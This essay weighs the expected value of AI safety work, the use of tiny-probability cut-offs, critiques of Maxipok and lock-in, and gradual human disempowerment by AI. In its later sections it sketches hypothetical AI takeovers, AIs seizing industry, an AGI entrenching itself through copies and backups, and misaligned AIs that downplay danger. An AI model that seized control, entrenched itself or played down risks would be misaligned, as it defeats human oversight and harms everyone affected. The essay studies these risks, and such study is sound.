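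Counting only the eight billion people alive now, the $10,000 gift to AI safety saves 0.8 of a life in expectation. Kosonen supposes that the same money would save 2.5 lives if spent on bed nets through the Against Malaria Foundation. The AI safety gift does better only if the expected number of future lives at stake exceeds 25 billion, and she calculates that an expected future of 265 years for humanity would be enough. Her starting risk is deliberately low. In a survey she cites, the median AI expert gave a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI at any time. At 5 per cent, the same gift would reduce the risk by 1 in 200 million and save 40 present lives in expectation.

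The number of future lives that one success secures depends on the dangers that follow. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the first paper in a series critical of such estimates, opens with Bostrom's claim about the value of cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point. Kosonen describes a model that gives much smaller values because it assumes that every century is equally valuable and equally dangerous. With a 20 per cent risk per century, the expected future is worth four centuries. Removing this century's risk entirely raises that to five, a gain of only one century. Larger values require a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which the risk falls and stays low. A single test of AI would fit that description if passing it made humanity safe for good.

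Estimates for a whole career come mostly from online posts whose writers stress that the numbers are rough. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses three models to estimate risk reduction in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* guesses what the whole field will achieve, then divides by the number of researchers. The student's post gives its results as equivalent donations to charity, but its inputs also imply a probability. The table's figures for the student's post and for *Estimates* are calculated from their inputs.

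| Source | Contribution | Reduction in probability of catastrophe | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, straight line | One extra career | 1 in 100,000 | Growth from 350 to 10,000 workers lowers the risk by 10 percentage points |
| *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, diminishing returns | One extra career | 1 in 20,000 | Growth to an ideal 100,000 workers lowers the risk by 20 points, and each new worker adds less |
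| *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, unequal workers | One existing career | 1 in 71,000 at the 10th percentile, 1 in 32,000 at the median, 1 in 3,700 at the 90th | 350 workers already lower the risk by 10 points, and a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect |
| *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* | One early career, ending when human-level AI arrives | Roughly 2 to 4 in 100 million | A 0.75% risk, cut by a twentieth with each doubling of research; 30% of the work is a real addition |
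| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, low guess | One researcher over 20 years | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 researchers share a 1% chance of a 1-point cut |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, middle guess | One researcher over 5 years | 1 in 100,000 | 2,500 researchers share a 50% chance of a 5-point cut |

The highest figure for one career is about 27,000 times the lowest, and most of that gap comes from different guesses about the field as a whole. In the model with unequal workers, for instance, the 350 people already in the field cut the risk by 10 percentage points. That figure is an assumption, and nobody has shown that they reduce the risk by anything like that much. The average worker in that model averts 286 microdooms, more than a worker at the 90th percentile, because a few people at the top account for most of the total.

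With diminishing returns, each additional worker also makes less difference in a larger field. If the 49-in-a-million estimate is based on the same 350 workers, it falls to about 16 in a million using the student's count of 1,100.

The result in the student's post depends heavily on one input. The student attributed the 0.75 per cent risk to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, but later learned that the group's 2022 estimate was 25 per cent. Replacing only that number multiplies the result by 33, to about one in a million. The student now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

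In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates what a whole society should spend. He values avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death at $100,000 per person, or $10 million per life. That $100,000 is more than a year's economic output per head, so if the danger falls within the next two decades, it could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk. In most of the scenarios he models, at least 1 per cent is justified even if future generations are given no weight. His answer depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, which is the slope of F. Even on Kosonen's low estimate of that slope, spending $1 billion would reduce the risk by 1 in 100,000, which Jones's valuation makes worth about $33 billion to 330 million Americans.

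### Kosonen's No Difference Argument

These sums give every probability its full weight, however small, so someone who treats probabilities below a cut-off as zero will reject them. Kosonen sets out this reasoning as the No Difference Argument: the chance of affecting whether an existential catastrophe happens is so small that people should ignore it. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, she calls it the strongest of three arguments that use such cut-offs against longtermism, the view that the far future matters most.

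Her donor with $10,000 faces three possible situations.

| | Catastrophe whatever she does | Her gift is decisive | No catastrophe whatever she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | about 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion | about 99.9% |
| She gives to AI safety | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| She does nothing | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |

If she ignores the middle column, giving to AI safety has the same result as doing nothing. A gift to the malaria charity is then clearly better, because Kosonen here treats it as certain to save two lives.

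Whether the gift to AI safety counts depends on the cut-off. Buffon's 1 in 10,000 and Condorcet's 1 in 144,768 both rule it out. The philosopher Bradley Monton has proposed 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks reasonable people may choose different cut-offs. Under his, the gift to AI safety counts, and so does a $10,000 gift to pandemic prevention, which Kosonen puts at 1 in 50 trillion. A gift to asteroid detection, at 1 in 33 quadrillion, does not count.

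She also objects to how the argument divides up the possibilities. An AI catastrophe could happen in many ways, and the donor need not treat them as a single possibility. A donor with a 10 per cent chance of averting catastrophe might instead divide that chance into 100,000 possibilities of one in a million each, and ignore every one as too unlikely to matter.

Cut-offs can also produce preferences that run in a circle. Kosonen's example uses a 5 per cent risk of AI catastrophe and an implausibly high cut-off of 2 per cent. "Pure" safety work lowers the risk to 3 per cent. "Mixed" safety work lowers it to 4 per cent and also saves one life. The malaria charity leaves the risk at 5 per cent and saves two lives. Comparing two options at a time, a person prefers pure work to the charity, because a 2-point reduction is large enough to count. She prefers the charity to mixed work, because a 1-point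 reduction does not count and the charity saves one more life. And she prefers mixed work to pure work, because the 1-point difference does not count and mixed work saves a life. Whichever option she picks, she prefers another. Comparing each option only with doing nothing avoids the circle, but she may then choose an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse.

### Should the group's probability count?

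In a version of Kosonen's asteroid case with invented numbers, five million operators each control a cheap defence with a one in a million chance of stopping the asteroid. If they all launch, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3 per cent. But each operator's own chance is below both Buffon's and Condorcet's cut-offs, so nobody who follows either will launch.

Kosonen's remedy, Collective Difference-Making, is to consider the group's chance of making the difference. Under this principle, an AI safety donor should look at what all the donors could achieve together. If the principle is sound, the No Difference Argument fails because the group's chance is large enough to count. If it is unsound, cut-offs lead to disaster in cases like the asteroid, and people have good reason to reject them. Kosonen concludes that the argument gives no reason to neglect existential risk in either case.

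Her own figures weaken the first half of that reply. The group's reduction of 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion is above Condorcet's cut-off but below Buffon's. She calls the estimate conservative, though, and at the surveyed experts' figure of 5 per cent for the risk, the same $1 billion would buy a reduction of 1 in 2,000, which is above both.

It is also hard to say why an individual should care about the group's chance. One answer is that groups have reasons to act and their members have reasons to do their part. Nefsky's answer is that an act can help bring about a result without making a difference to it, as long as it is still open whether enough people will act. Kosonen doubts that Nefsky would extend this to the asteroid case, where each launch might succeed by itself. Rule-consequentialists, who follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, would presumably launch.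 An act-utilitarian can again reply that she chooses only among her own options.

Evidential decision theory is more promising for her. On that theory, a person should choose the act that would be the best news about what will happen, whether or not the act causes it. If the operators think alike, one operator's decision to launch is evidence that the others will launch too, and the chance she considers is no longer tiny. But if her decision is little evidence of theirs, the theory gives a person with a cut-off no reason to launch.

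Kosonen admits other difficulties. A lone operator should not launch, but an identical operator with equally good equipment and five million counterparts should. It seems strange for the counterparts to matter if they are on distant planets, each facing its own asteroid. Yet ignoring them brings back the original problem on a larger scale, because every planet may then decide not to defend itself. It is also unclear which choices are similar enough to group together, or whether the others must actually act for the group's chance to count.

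People who don't discount probabilities, however small, avoid these questions. If all the other operators launch, the last operator's launch changes the outcome only if theirs all miss and hers hits. The chance of that is about 1 in 150 million. With eight billion lives at stake, her launch still saves about 53 lives in expectation, which is well worth a small sacrifice.

### Which small probabilities are troubling?

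Gregory Lewis argues in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that people rarely need a special rule for small probabilities of this kind. He conservatively suggests that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging at one in a million or above, since people routinely insure against risks of that size and consider it prudent. Astronomers watch for asteroids large enough to end civilisation, even though he puts the chance of such a collision at between one in a million and one in 10 million per century. He also estimates the chance of casting the decisive vote at roughly 1 to 10 divided by the number of voters. A strict cut-off at one in a million would therefore make voting for the public good pointless in any election with more than ten million voters.

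By this standard, the worry doesn't apply to any of the careers in the microdooms models, and the student's corrected estimate is borderline. The worry does apply to Kosonen's $10,000 gift, whose chance of 1 in 10 billion is the figure Lewis gives as an example of a "reasonably pascalian" probability.

But he adds that people can make almost any risk look tiny by dividing it finely enough. On his rough estimate, crossing a road once without looking adds about an 8 in a million chance of serious injury, but doing so daily for 80 years adds up to about a one in five chance. He therefore relaxes his test to require only that a risk reach one in a million on some reasonable way of dividing it. A hundred thousand donors who each gave $10,000 would together reach 1 in 100,000. This resembles Kosonen's appeal to the group, but Lewis uses it only to decide when to stop worrying about Pascal's mugging.

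In the discussion of his post, one commenter suggests that the size of a probability matters less than the evidence for it. If good astronomical data showed that tracking asteroids had a one in a trillion chance of averting extinction, the commenter thinks people should act on it. The commenter is troubled by probabilities that somebody has more or less made up, which could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Another commenter thinks the researcher's case is of this kind. Estimating whether a year of AI safety work will prevent catastrophe might involve five quantities, each uncertain by a factor of ten, and in the worst case those errors multiply to a factor of 100,000. The published figures for one career differ by a factor of about 27,000.

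A third commenter proposes rejecting the reasoning if it supports the opposite action equally well. The argument for giving a wallet to the man who demands it fails this test, because some unseen stranger is just as likely to reward the victim for refusing. The argument for safety work would also fail if the work were as likely to raise the risk as to lower it. The same even split left the invented unit of effort with no value.

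Lewis agrees that weak evidence matters, but he would rather lower the estimate than throw it out. Someone who finds the whole subject outlandish might divide her estimate by 100 or more, and should then take the result at face value. A hundredfold discount would reduce a career's chance of averting catastrophe from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million, or 800 lives saved in expectation.

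## Is the long-term future either nearly perfect or nearly worthless?

Estimates of how many lives an act saves treat every future without a catastrophe as equally good. If some of those futures are far better than others, a person could also do good by improving the future humanity gets if it survives. Bostrom's best-known rule, Maxipok, does not include such improvements. He thinks that people who want to do good impartially should "maximise the probability of an OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

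Bostrom offers this as a rule of thumb. Nick Beckstead argued that smaller but lasting improvements to the future might deserve as much attention as existential risk. In his 2013 reply, Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is useful to the extent that likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. If many equally plausible futures vary continuously in value, he wrote, the concept becomes "a less useful tool for thinking about our choices". He leaned towards the sharp division because extinction is close to all-or-nothing and many fairly good civilisations might approach the best course over time.

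In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi dispute Dichotomy, a precise version of the idea that the long-term future will be either nearly perfect or nearly worthless. Dichotomy concerns the difference that intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe. It holds if the possible values of that difference form two clusters, one near zero and one very high, with little probability between them, and if nothing people do can move the outcome outside those clusters.

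### Two ways to improve the future

MacAskill and Assadi compare each act x with a baseline act b, in which a person simply wastes the time or money she controls. They split the gain in expected value into two parts:

Gain from x = (P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>)K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub>(K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>)

P<sub>x</sub> and P<sub>b</sub> are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe after each act. K<sub>x</sub> and K<sub>b</sub> are the expected values of the future after each act if no catastrophe happens, on a scale where a catastrophe is worth zero. The first part is the act's existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe less likely. The second part is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better if no catastrophe happens. The second part is multiplied by P<sub>x</sub> because that improvement is realized only if catastrophe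 is avoided.

Their main example is a choice about whether to create a strong world government. Small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone, and there is a 1 per cent chance that they will do so this century. The government would remove that risk, but it would permanently reduce cultural diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time.

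| Symbol | Meaning in this case | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P<sub>b</sub> | Chance of avoiding extinction without the world government | 0.99 |
| P<sub>x</sub> | Chance of avoiding extinction with it | 1 |
| K<sub>b</sub> | Value of the surviving future without it | 1 |
| K<sub>x</sub> | Value of the surviving future with it | 0.95 |

The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, for a total of −0.04. The world government therefore makes things worse in expectation, yet anyone following Maxipok would support it. On these figures, the government would be worth having if the terrorists' chance of success were above 5 per cent.

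If Dichotomy were true, the second part of the formula, trajectory impact, would hardly matter. Suppose every surviving future were worth between 0.99 and 1. Then no act could have a trajectory impact above 0.01, while an act that removed a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe would have an existential impact of about 0.2. MacAskill and Assadi accept that Dichotomy would vindicate Maxipok if people can change the chance of ending up in the bad cluster and if differences within each cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the clusters. They define Maxipok roughly as the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any act that achieves 90 per cent of the best possible total gain also achieves something like 88 per cent of the best possible existential impact.

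### Convergence on the best societies

Perhaps any society that reaches 1 per cent of the possible value will go on to reach 90 per cent, so none would settle in between. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity. Objects that come close enough fall in or go into orbit, and the rest escape.

They doubt that societies behave like this. An immortal dictator with secure control of the world would face no competition pushing him towards any particular kind of society. He might learn what is morally best and not care. If he suspected that learning this would change his mind, he could refuse to hear the arguments.

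A better argument for convergence is based on how people spend money as they grow richer. Most people eventually run out of things they want for themselves, but someone who cares about a cause can always give more to it. For example, a person's satisfaction might be ln x + y/1,000, where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she gives to good causes. An extra pound spent on herself adds about 1/x, while an extra pound given away adds 1/1,000, so she spends her first 1,000 pounds on herself and gives away the rest. With 900 pounds she gives nothing, with 2,000 she gives half, and with a million she gives 99.9 per cent. A very rich civilisation whose members had even a weak wish to do good would therefore spend nearly everything on doing good.

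MacAskill and Assadi reply that a rich person's insatiable desire may not be a desire to do good. She might want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems as other people collect stamps. If many people each want to be the richest person in existence, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. People who sincerely want to do good can also be wrong about what is good, and might spend their fortunes on endless temples to their god.

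One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, partly defends convergence. People who want to do whatever is right will be uncertain what that is, and if they pool their evidence, their opinions should grow closer, so their futures would look much alike. The reader admits that this doesn't work for people attached to particular causes, since someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows could agree on every fact and still want different things.

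### A ceiling on value

Dichotomy might also hold if value had a ceiling that surviving civilisations could easily approach. MacAskill and Assadi consider theories on which the value of an outcome is f(W), where W is the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives and f always rises but never passes a limit. If f is tanh, for example, a total of 1 gives 76 per cent of the maximum value, 2 gives 96 per cent and 3 gives 99.5 per cent. If every surviving civilisation reached at least 3, their outcomes would be almost equally valuable.

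The idea of a ceiling on how good the future can be has some intuitive appeal. Suppose a hundred billion very happy people are alive at any given time, free and at peace, with the Earth's environment restored. The two philosophers can't think of any future so good that they would give up a guarantee of this one for a 0.1 per cent chance of the better future and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction.

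But the ceiling would have to be low enough for most surviving futures to come close to it and high enough that the world isn't already there, or survival would add little. A ceiling would also make the right choice today depend on how well ancient peoples and distant aliens have fared, because their wellbeing counts toward it. If there are very many aliens, humanity can change the total only slightly. The curve f is almost a straight line over such a small change, so a person who believed in the ceiling would act much like someone who didn't.

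Bad futures cause more trouble, because there seems to be no limit to how bad a future can be, even if there is a limit to how good it can be. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which huge numbers of beings across the solar system suffer terribly through very long lives. Someone could use a technology that has probability p of ending civilisation painlessly before the suffering starts, and that otherwise makes the future population ten times larger. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, she should use it only if p is above 90 per cent. (The paper prints the condition as p below 0.1, which appears to be a slip.) They find it fairly plausible that badness grows in proportion to the number of victims, and they think that adding more victims could make any such future twice as bad.

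Bad futures could then range from slightly bad to almost unimaginably bad, with no reason to cluster. About 10<sup>22</sup> star systems are within reach. If one planet of happy people is near the ceiling, the worst possible future is more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as far below zero as the best is above it. A chance of more than one in 10<sup>22</sup> of that worst future would then make human survival bad in expectation, and promoting extinction might be one of the best things to do. That conclusion is a problem for defenders of Maxipok. The forum reader who partly defends convergence thinks vast numbers of miserable lives are very unlikely, except where someone deliberately creates suffering as a threat. But a very unlikely future can still have a far higher chance than one in 10<sup>22</sup>.

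### The best use of resources

Dichotomy could be true without convergence or a ceiling if one use of matter and energy were vastly better than the others people are likely to choose. MacAskill and Assadi call this best use "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be whatever computing hardware produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilisation that didn't set out to make valorium would have a future worth almost nothing compared with one that did.

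They claim that, among the ways future civilisations are likely to use resources, the ordinary ones produce on average less than a thousandth as much value per unit of resources as the best ones. This average leaves out uses that produce nothing good. The fact that most possible arrangements of matter are worthless doesn't support the claim, because people can deliberately make rare arrangements, such as working cars.

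Some people's accounts suggest that peak experiences can be far more intense than others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of what he felt during his epileptic episodes were worth ten years of life. In a preliminary survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

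On the other hand, perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasure does too. That would make extreme peaks of pleasure less likely, but the pattern might hold only within each kind of experience, not between kinds. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but holding one baby may still be many times better than eating ice cream.

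The philosophers also suggest imagining a person who can choose between ten years as good as the best moments of her life so far and a gamble. The gamble has a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best experience possible, and otherwise gives her ten years that feel neither good nor bad. If the best possible experience were more than a thousand times better than her best so far, the gamble would have the higher expected value. Most people would probably hesitate to take it, though this may be because they can't imagine an experience that good. Evolution also favoured extreme pain over extreme joy in humans, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time. Other kinds of mind might be capable of much better experiences than humans are.

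MacAskill and Assadi take no position on whether the best uses of resources are far better than the rest, but they deny that this would establish Dichotomy even if they were.

### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium were a thousand times better than anything else, different groups might control different parts of the universe, and only some might make it. If those groups controlled 30 per cent of all resources and everyone else used theirs in ordinary ways, the future would have about 30 per cent of its best possible value, and if they controlled 70 per cent, about 70 per cent. *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's short summary of the paper, states that the value of the future "scales continuously with what fraction of resources go to which groups". Individuals might also divide their own budgets between valorium and other things. A ceiling on value wouldn't make Dichotomy true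 either if some groups produced suffering.

The same forum reader replies that enough division could make futures more alike. If a thousand territories each had an independent 30 per cent chance of making valorium, the total would almost always fall between 27 and 33 per cent of the best possible value. Surviving futures would then form one cluster and extinction another, so the reader concludes that surviving until the division would matter most. But Dichotomy also requires that nobody can move the clusters. If better public debate before the division raised each territory's chance from 30 to 40 per cent, the upper cluster would move to about 40. The reader's objection therefore depends on how hard it is to influence many territories at once.

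MacAskill and Assadi also argue from uncertainty. Suppose someone gives equal odds to two pictures of the future. In one, its value is certain to be near zero or near the maximum. In the other, every value from zero to the maximum is equally likely. She should then give a 40 per cent chance to a value between 10 and 90 per cent of the maximum, which is far too high for Dichotomy to hold.

They recognise a problem with this argument. If the best futures are much better on the hypotheses that support Dichotomy, those hypotheses might deserve more weight than their probabilities suggest. For example, someone might give a 90 per cent chance to the view that the best uses of resources are 10 times as good as ordinary ones, and a 10 per cent chance to the view that they are 1,000 times as good. If the value of ordinary uses is held fixed, the expected ratio is 109, and the less likely view contributes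 100 of that. But a 1 per cent chance of a ratio of 100,000 would contribute 1,000, and a one in a million chance of a ratio of 10 billion would contribute 10,000. The most extreme hypothesis would always dominate the calculation, which the two philosophers take as a reason to distrust this way of comparing the hypotheses.

### Would smaller changes last?

Someone who gives up Dichotomy might still argue that the effects of every change short of extinction eventually disappear. Wars and dictatorships end, and perhaps in a million years they will have left no trace. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this argument would justify maximising the chance that the civilisation humans began survives, which is a narrower rule than Maxipok. That rule wouldn't support work on AI alignment, because AIs that killed everyone could carry the civilisation on.

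They also think the premise is probably false. Lock-in is an event after which a civilisation's values, institutions or shares of power become effectively permanent, and they consider it at least as likely this century as extinction. Artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, could cause it. Such a system could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself, storing backups in many places and checking its goals against the originals. Space settlement could also cause lock-in if the distances between stars make a settled system easy to defend, because the first division of territory might then last.

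Temporary power can become permanent in stages. A dictator might hold power for 10 years, use that time to secure 20 more, and have artificial general intelligence before those 20 years end.

The same forum reader doubts that even an AI's values would stay fixed. As an AI keeps learning, the concepts people used to write its goals may come to mean something different to it. Checking its goals against a backup might not prevent this, because the wording would be the same.

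### Are most bad lock-ins catastrophes anyway?

In his forum comments (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*), Cotton-Barratt objects that the two philosophers argue against an unusually strong version of Dichotomy. He finds a weaker version more plausible, in which most lock-ins that would predictably move humanity away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10 per cent as good as it would be without them. Losing that much value would count as an existential catastrophe, so a person following Maxipok would already be trying to prevent most of these lock-ins.

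If most bad lock-ins would destroy nearly all of the future's value, the exceptions may matter little. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 equally likely bad lock-ins, of which ninety would leave 5 per cent of the future's value and ten would leave 70 per cent. The ninety would account for about 97 per cent of the expected loss, so someone who ignored the other ten would miss very little. But ignoring the milder lock-ins would be a mistake if they were much more likely or much easier to prevent. Cotton-Barratt accepts that some futures would be neither nearly perfect nor nearly worthless, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

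He also argues that a single wrong answer can't refute a rule of thumb, because the rule only has to give better answers than the available alternatives. In his view, MacAskill and Assadi show at most that some highly valuable acts do little to reduce existential risk. Before abandoning Maxipok, he would want practical guidance on finding better acts and an argument that following this guidance would work better on average. He has argued against treating Maxipok as a guide for nearly everyone, while roughly accepting Dichotomy, because other rules of thumb might be more effective.

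Much of this disagreement disappears in practice. MacAskill and Assadi want to keep power over AI widely distributed and to prevent would-be dictators from designing permanent institutions. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would destroy more than 90 per cent of the future's value could support the same projects under Maxipok. The two sides still differ over milder losses, like the 5 per cent loss in the world government example.

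### Drawing the line

Whether a loss counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on the definition. Greaves compares an event with the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. Let V<sub>0</sub> be the expected value of the future before the event, V<sub>C</sub> its expected value if the event happened, and V<sub>X</sub> its expected value if humanity went extinct. The event is an existential catastrophe if

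V<sub>0</sub> − V<sub>C</sub> > α(V<sub>0</sub> − V<sub>X</sub>)

where α is a large fraction. She thinks the choice of α is somewhat vague or arbitrary, like the concept itself. The table shows what the two values she considers reasonable would mean for some invented events, if V<sub>0</sub> is 100 and V<sub>X</sub> is 0.

| Event | Expected value left | A catastrophe if α is 50%? | A catastrophe if α is 90%? |
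|---|---|---|---|
| A dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow | About 1 | Yes | Yes |
| A lock-in that loses 60% of the value | 40 | Yes | No |
| A lock-in that loses 51% | 49 | Yes | No |
| A lock-in that loses 49% | 51 | No | No |

The last two events are almost equally bad, but if α is 50 per cent, a person following Maxipok would try to prevent only the worse one. If α is 90 per cent, that person would ignore both, as well as the lock-in that loses 60 per cent.

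Greaves uses her dictatorship case to test definitions based on humanity's "potential". If potential means the best future that is still possible, the dictatorship hasn't destroyed it, because people might yet overthrow the regime. But almost all the expected value is gone, and it seems wrong to deny that this is an existential catastrophe. She concludes that a sensible definition in terms of potential amounts to one in terms of expected value, which has no natural breaks.

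Whether a lock-in counts as a catastrophe also depends on the value it is compared with. Suppose a future without any bad lock-in would be worth 90, but bad lock-ins are likely enough that the expected value is only 30. A lock-in that left a future worth 8 would be a catastrophe by Cotton-Barratt's test, because 8 is less than a tenth of 90. It would also lose 73 per cent of the expected value, which makes it a catastrophe by Greaves's test if α is 50 per cent but not if α is 90 per cent.

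Greaves also discusses the opposite kind of event, an existential eucatastrophe, which raises expected value by an amount comparable to its previous level. If a great future worth 100 and a poor one worth 1 are equally likely, the expected value is 50.5. Securing the great future nearly doubles that, and losing it removes 98 per cent, so work to secure it both reduces existential risk and raises the chance of a eucatastrophe. If the great future is already 99 per cent likely, securing it adds only about 1 per cent, which is too little to count as a eucatastrophe, although losing it would still be a catastrophe.

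MacAskill and Assadi also set a threshold, though a much lower one. They think people should concentrate on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. The choice about the world government changes it by about 4 per cent, roughly 40 times the threshold.

### What one person could shift

No single person is likely to change the future's expected value by 0.1 per cent, but if resources are divided among groups, one person can aim to shift a tiny share to the groups that would use them well. Suppose those groups are on course to control 30 per cent of resources, the rest would be worth almost nothing, and humanity has an 80 per cent chance of survival. On a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, raising the chance of survival by one in a million adds 0.3 millionths, while shifting a millionth of all resources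 to the better groups adds 0.8 millionths. Shifting the resources may be harder than raising the chance of survival by the same amount, and nobody has good estimates of how hard either is.

If the shares can move by such small amounts, her gain doesn't depend on reaching a threshold. The future is slightly better with 31 per cent of resources in good hands than with 30, and better again with 32. She still faces a form of the inefficacy problem, because a campaign to move the shares can have its own threshold, so her effort might not move them at all.

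She also has to know which groups would use resources well. If she is as likely to back the wrong values as the right ones, her expected gain is zero, and other people will be pushing for their own values. Another forum reader thinks the great advantage of Maxipok is that it avoids this problem. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values should become permanent.

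Some of the measures that MacAskill and Assadi recommend require less agreement. They suggest treaties on space and on the rights of digital beings, with each treaty lapsing unless governments renew it, and a temporary ban on claiming resources beyond Earth. Someone who distrusts their judgement about whose values are best could work on these measures, since they postpone the division of resources and allow more time to find out.

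## Could humanity lose control by degrees?

The measures that MacAskill and Assadi recommend assume that people will still divide up the world's resources. People could lose that role slowly, by handing one decision after another to AI systems.

"A gradual loss of control" can mean a loss that takes a long time or one that stops before it is complete. The table gives a scenario for each combination of speed and extent. The sudden, total loss is the takeover Yudkowsky expects, and the other three scenarios are invented.

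| | People lose all control | People lose some control |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | An AI with a decisive strategic advantage takes over within days, and people never have a say again | A group of AIs seizes part of the world's industry in a week, then its attack stalls, and a settlement leaves it in charge of that part |
| Gradual | Over fifty years, companies, voters and governments hand every important decision to AIs, then find that they can't take any of them back | Over fifty years, AIs come to run most of the economy, but people still own a third of the capital and still make the laws |

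Writers on gradual loss of control mostly describe a slow path to a total loss. People might later undo any loss of control, and only a permanent one can be an existential catastrophe.

### Societies that no longer need people

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave this slow path its usual name, gradual disempowerment. They argued in a machine-learning conference paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, that it could happen without an AI that seeks power or a plot among several AIs. Their argument requires only that AI improve steadily until it can compete with people at nearly everything a society needs, including work, decision-making, art and companionship.

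New technology has usually made people better off on average, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may not, since economies, states and cultures have served people only because they needed people to function. Employers need workers, so they have to offer wages that attract them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so rulers have a reason to keep the population healthy and fairly content. Ideas need living people to spread them, so a creed that starved its followers would soon die out.

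AI could remove each of these needs. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less to fear from angry citizens. If AIs write most of the stories and arguments people encounter, beliefs that harm people can keep spreading. This could happen without anyone wanting it, because a company that insists on human managers may lose its customers to one that doesn't.

Losing influence in one part of society can then weaken people's influence in others. Suppose people lose their jobs to AI and turn to politics for protection. The companies that gain from automation can spend some of their profits on lobbying and winning over the public. If they succeed, they automate more and have more to spend, while the workers they replaced can no longer threaten to strike. Meanwhile, the state comes to depend on the companies' taxes.

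Humanity also has no central authority that could notice the trend and stop it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as people's collective capacity to set and reset the goals that shape their future. Each firm, office or household may have good reasons for delegating, but the loss of control builds up from their separate choices. The paper attributes humanity's past resilience to the variety of its parts, which tend not to fail in the same way at the same time. If most of them came to rely on a few similar AI models, humanity would be less resilient.

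Conversations with today's chatbots provide some evidence about small losses of this kind. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines them for "situational disempowerment", in which relying on an AI leaves someone with a distorted view of reality, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. Deferring to an AI doesn't count by itself, since a person who follows good advice may lose nothing. The paper connects this to Kulveit and colleagues' scenario through competition. If teams of people and AIs work more cheaply than people alone but produce work that departs from human values, a growing share of important work could depart from those values too. The chatbot evidence shows only where such a process might start, because a person can still stop using the chatbot and reconsider.

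### Everyone, or everyone except a few?

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks a few people are more likely to end up with most of the power than humanity as a whole is to lose it. His main reason is that if human labour becomes worthless, income will go to the owners of capital, who by default are human. AIs might earn wages, but people can copy AIs quickly, so competition among the copies could push wages down to the cost of running the AIs. If wages stayed above that, governments could tax them at more than half.

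He makes similar replies about culture and the state. AIs may produce most culture, but people with money will still choose what to consume, and others will copy the people who seem to be flourishing. A few dozen people run the leading countries and AI companies. If AIs are aligned, these people will have truthful advisers to warn them if they are about to lose power, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

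Davidson's argument is more reassuring for owners of capital than for everyone else. A person with no capital and no useful work might notice little difference between rule by fifty people and rule by AIs. Davidson accepts this, and thinks Kulveit and colleagues have found a new way for power to become concentrated, through markets rather than a coup.

He also builds the strongest version he can of the case he doubts, and finds it more convincing than he expected. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs of countries. Their AIs don't seek power, but they are somewhat misaligned, and whoever deploys them freely gets ahead. People adopt beliefs that justify profitable choices, such as that an AI's own preferences deserve respect or that the world twenty years from now doesn't matter, and they choose AIs that play down the danger. The people who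 hold out control less of the economy every year.

This scenario requires AIs that are neither well aligned nor badly misaligned. Badly misaligned AIs would seize power, and well aligned ones would look after human interests even while making most decisions. Davidson thinks refusing to hand control to well aligned AIs could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. Readers of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* disagree about how much alignment would help. One thinks current technical plans are necessary but not sufficient, because nobody knows what to do after they succeed. Another disputes this and points to corrigibility, an AI's readiness to accept correction.

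### A slow path to a sudden collapse

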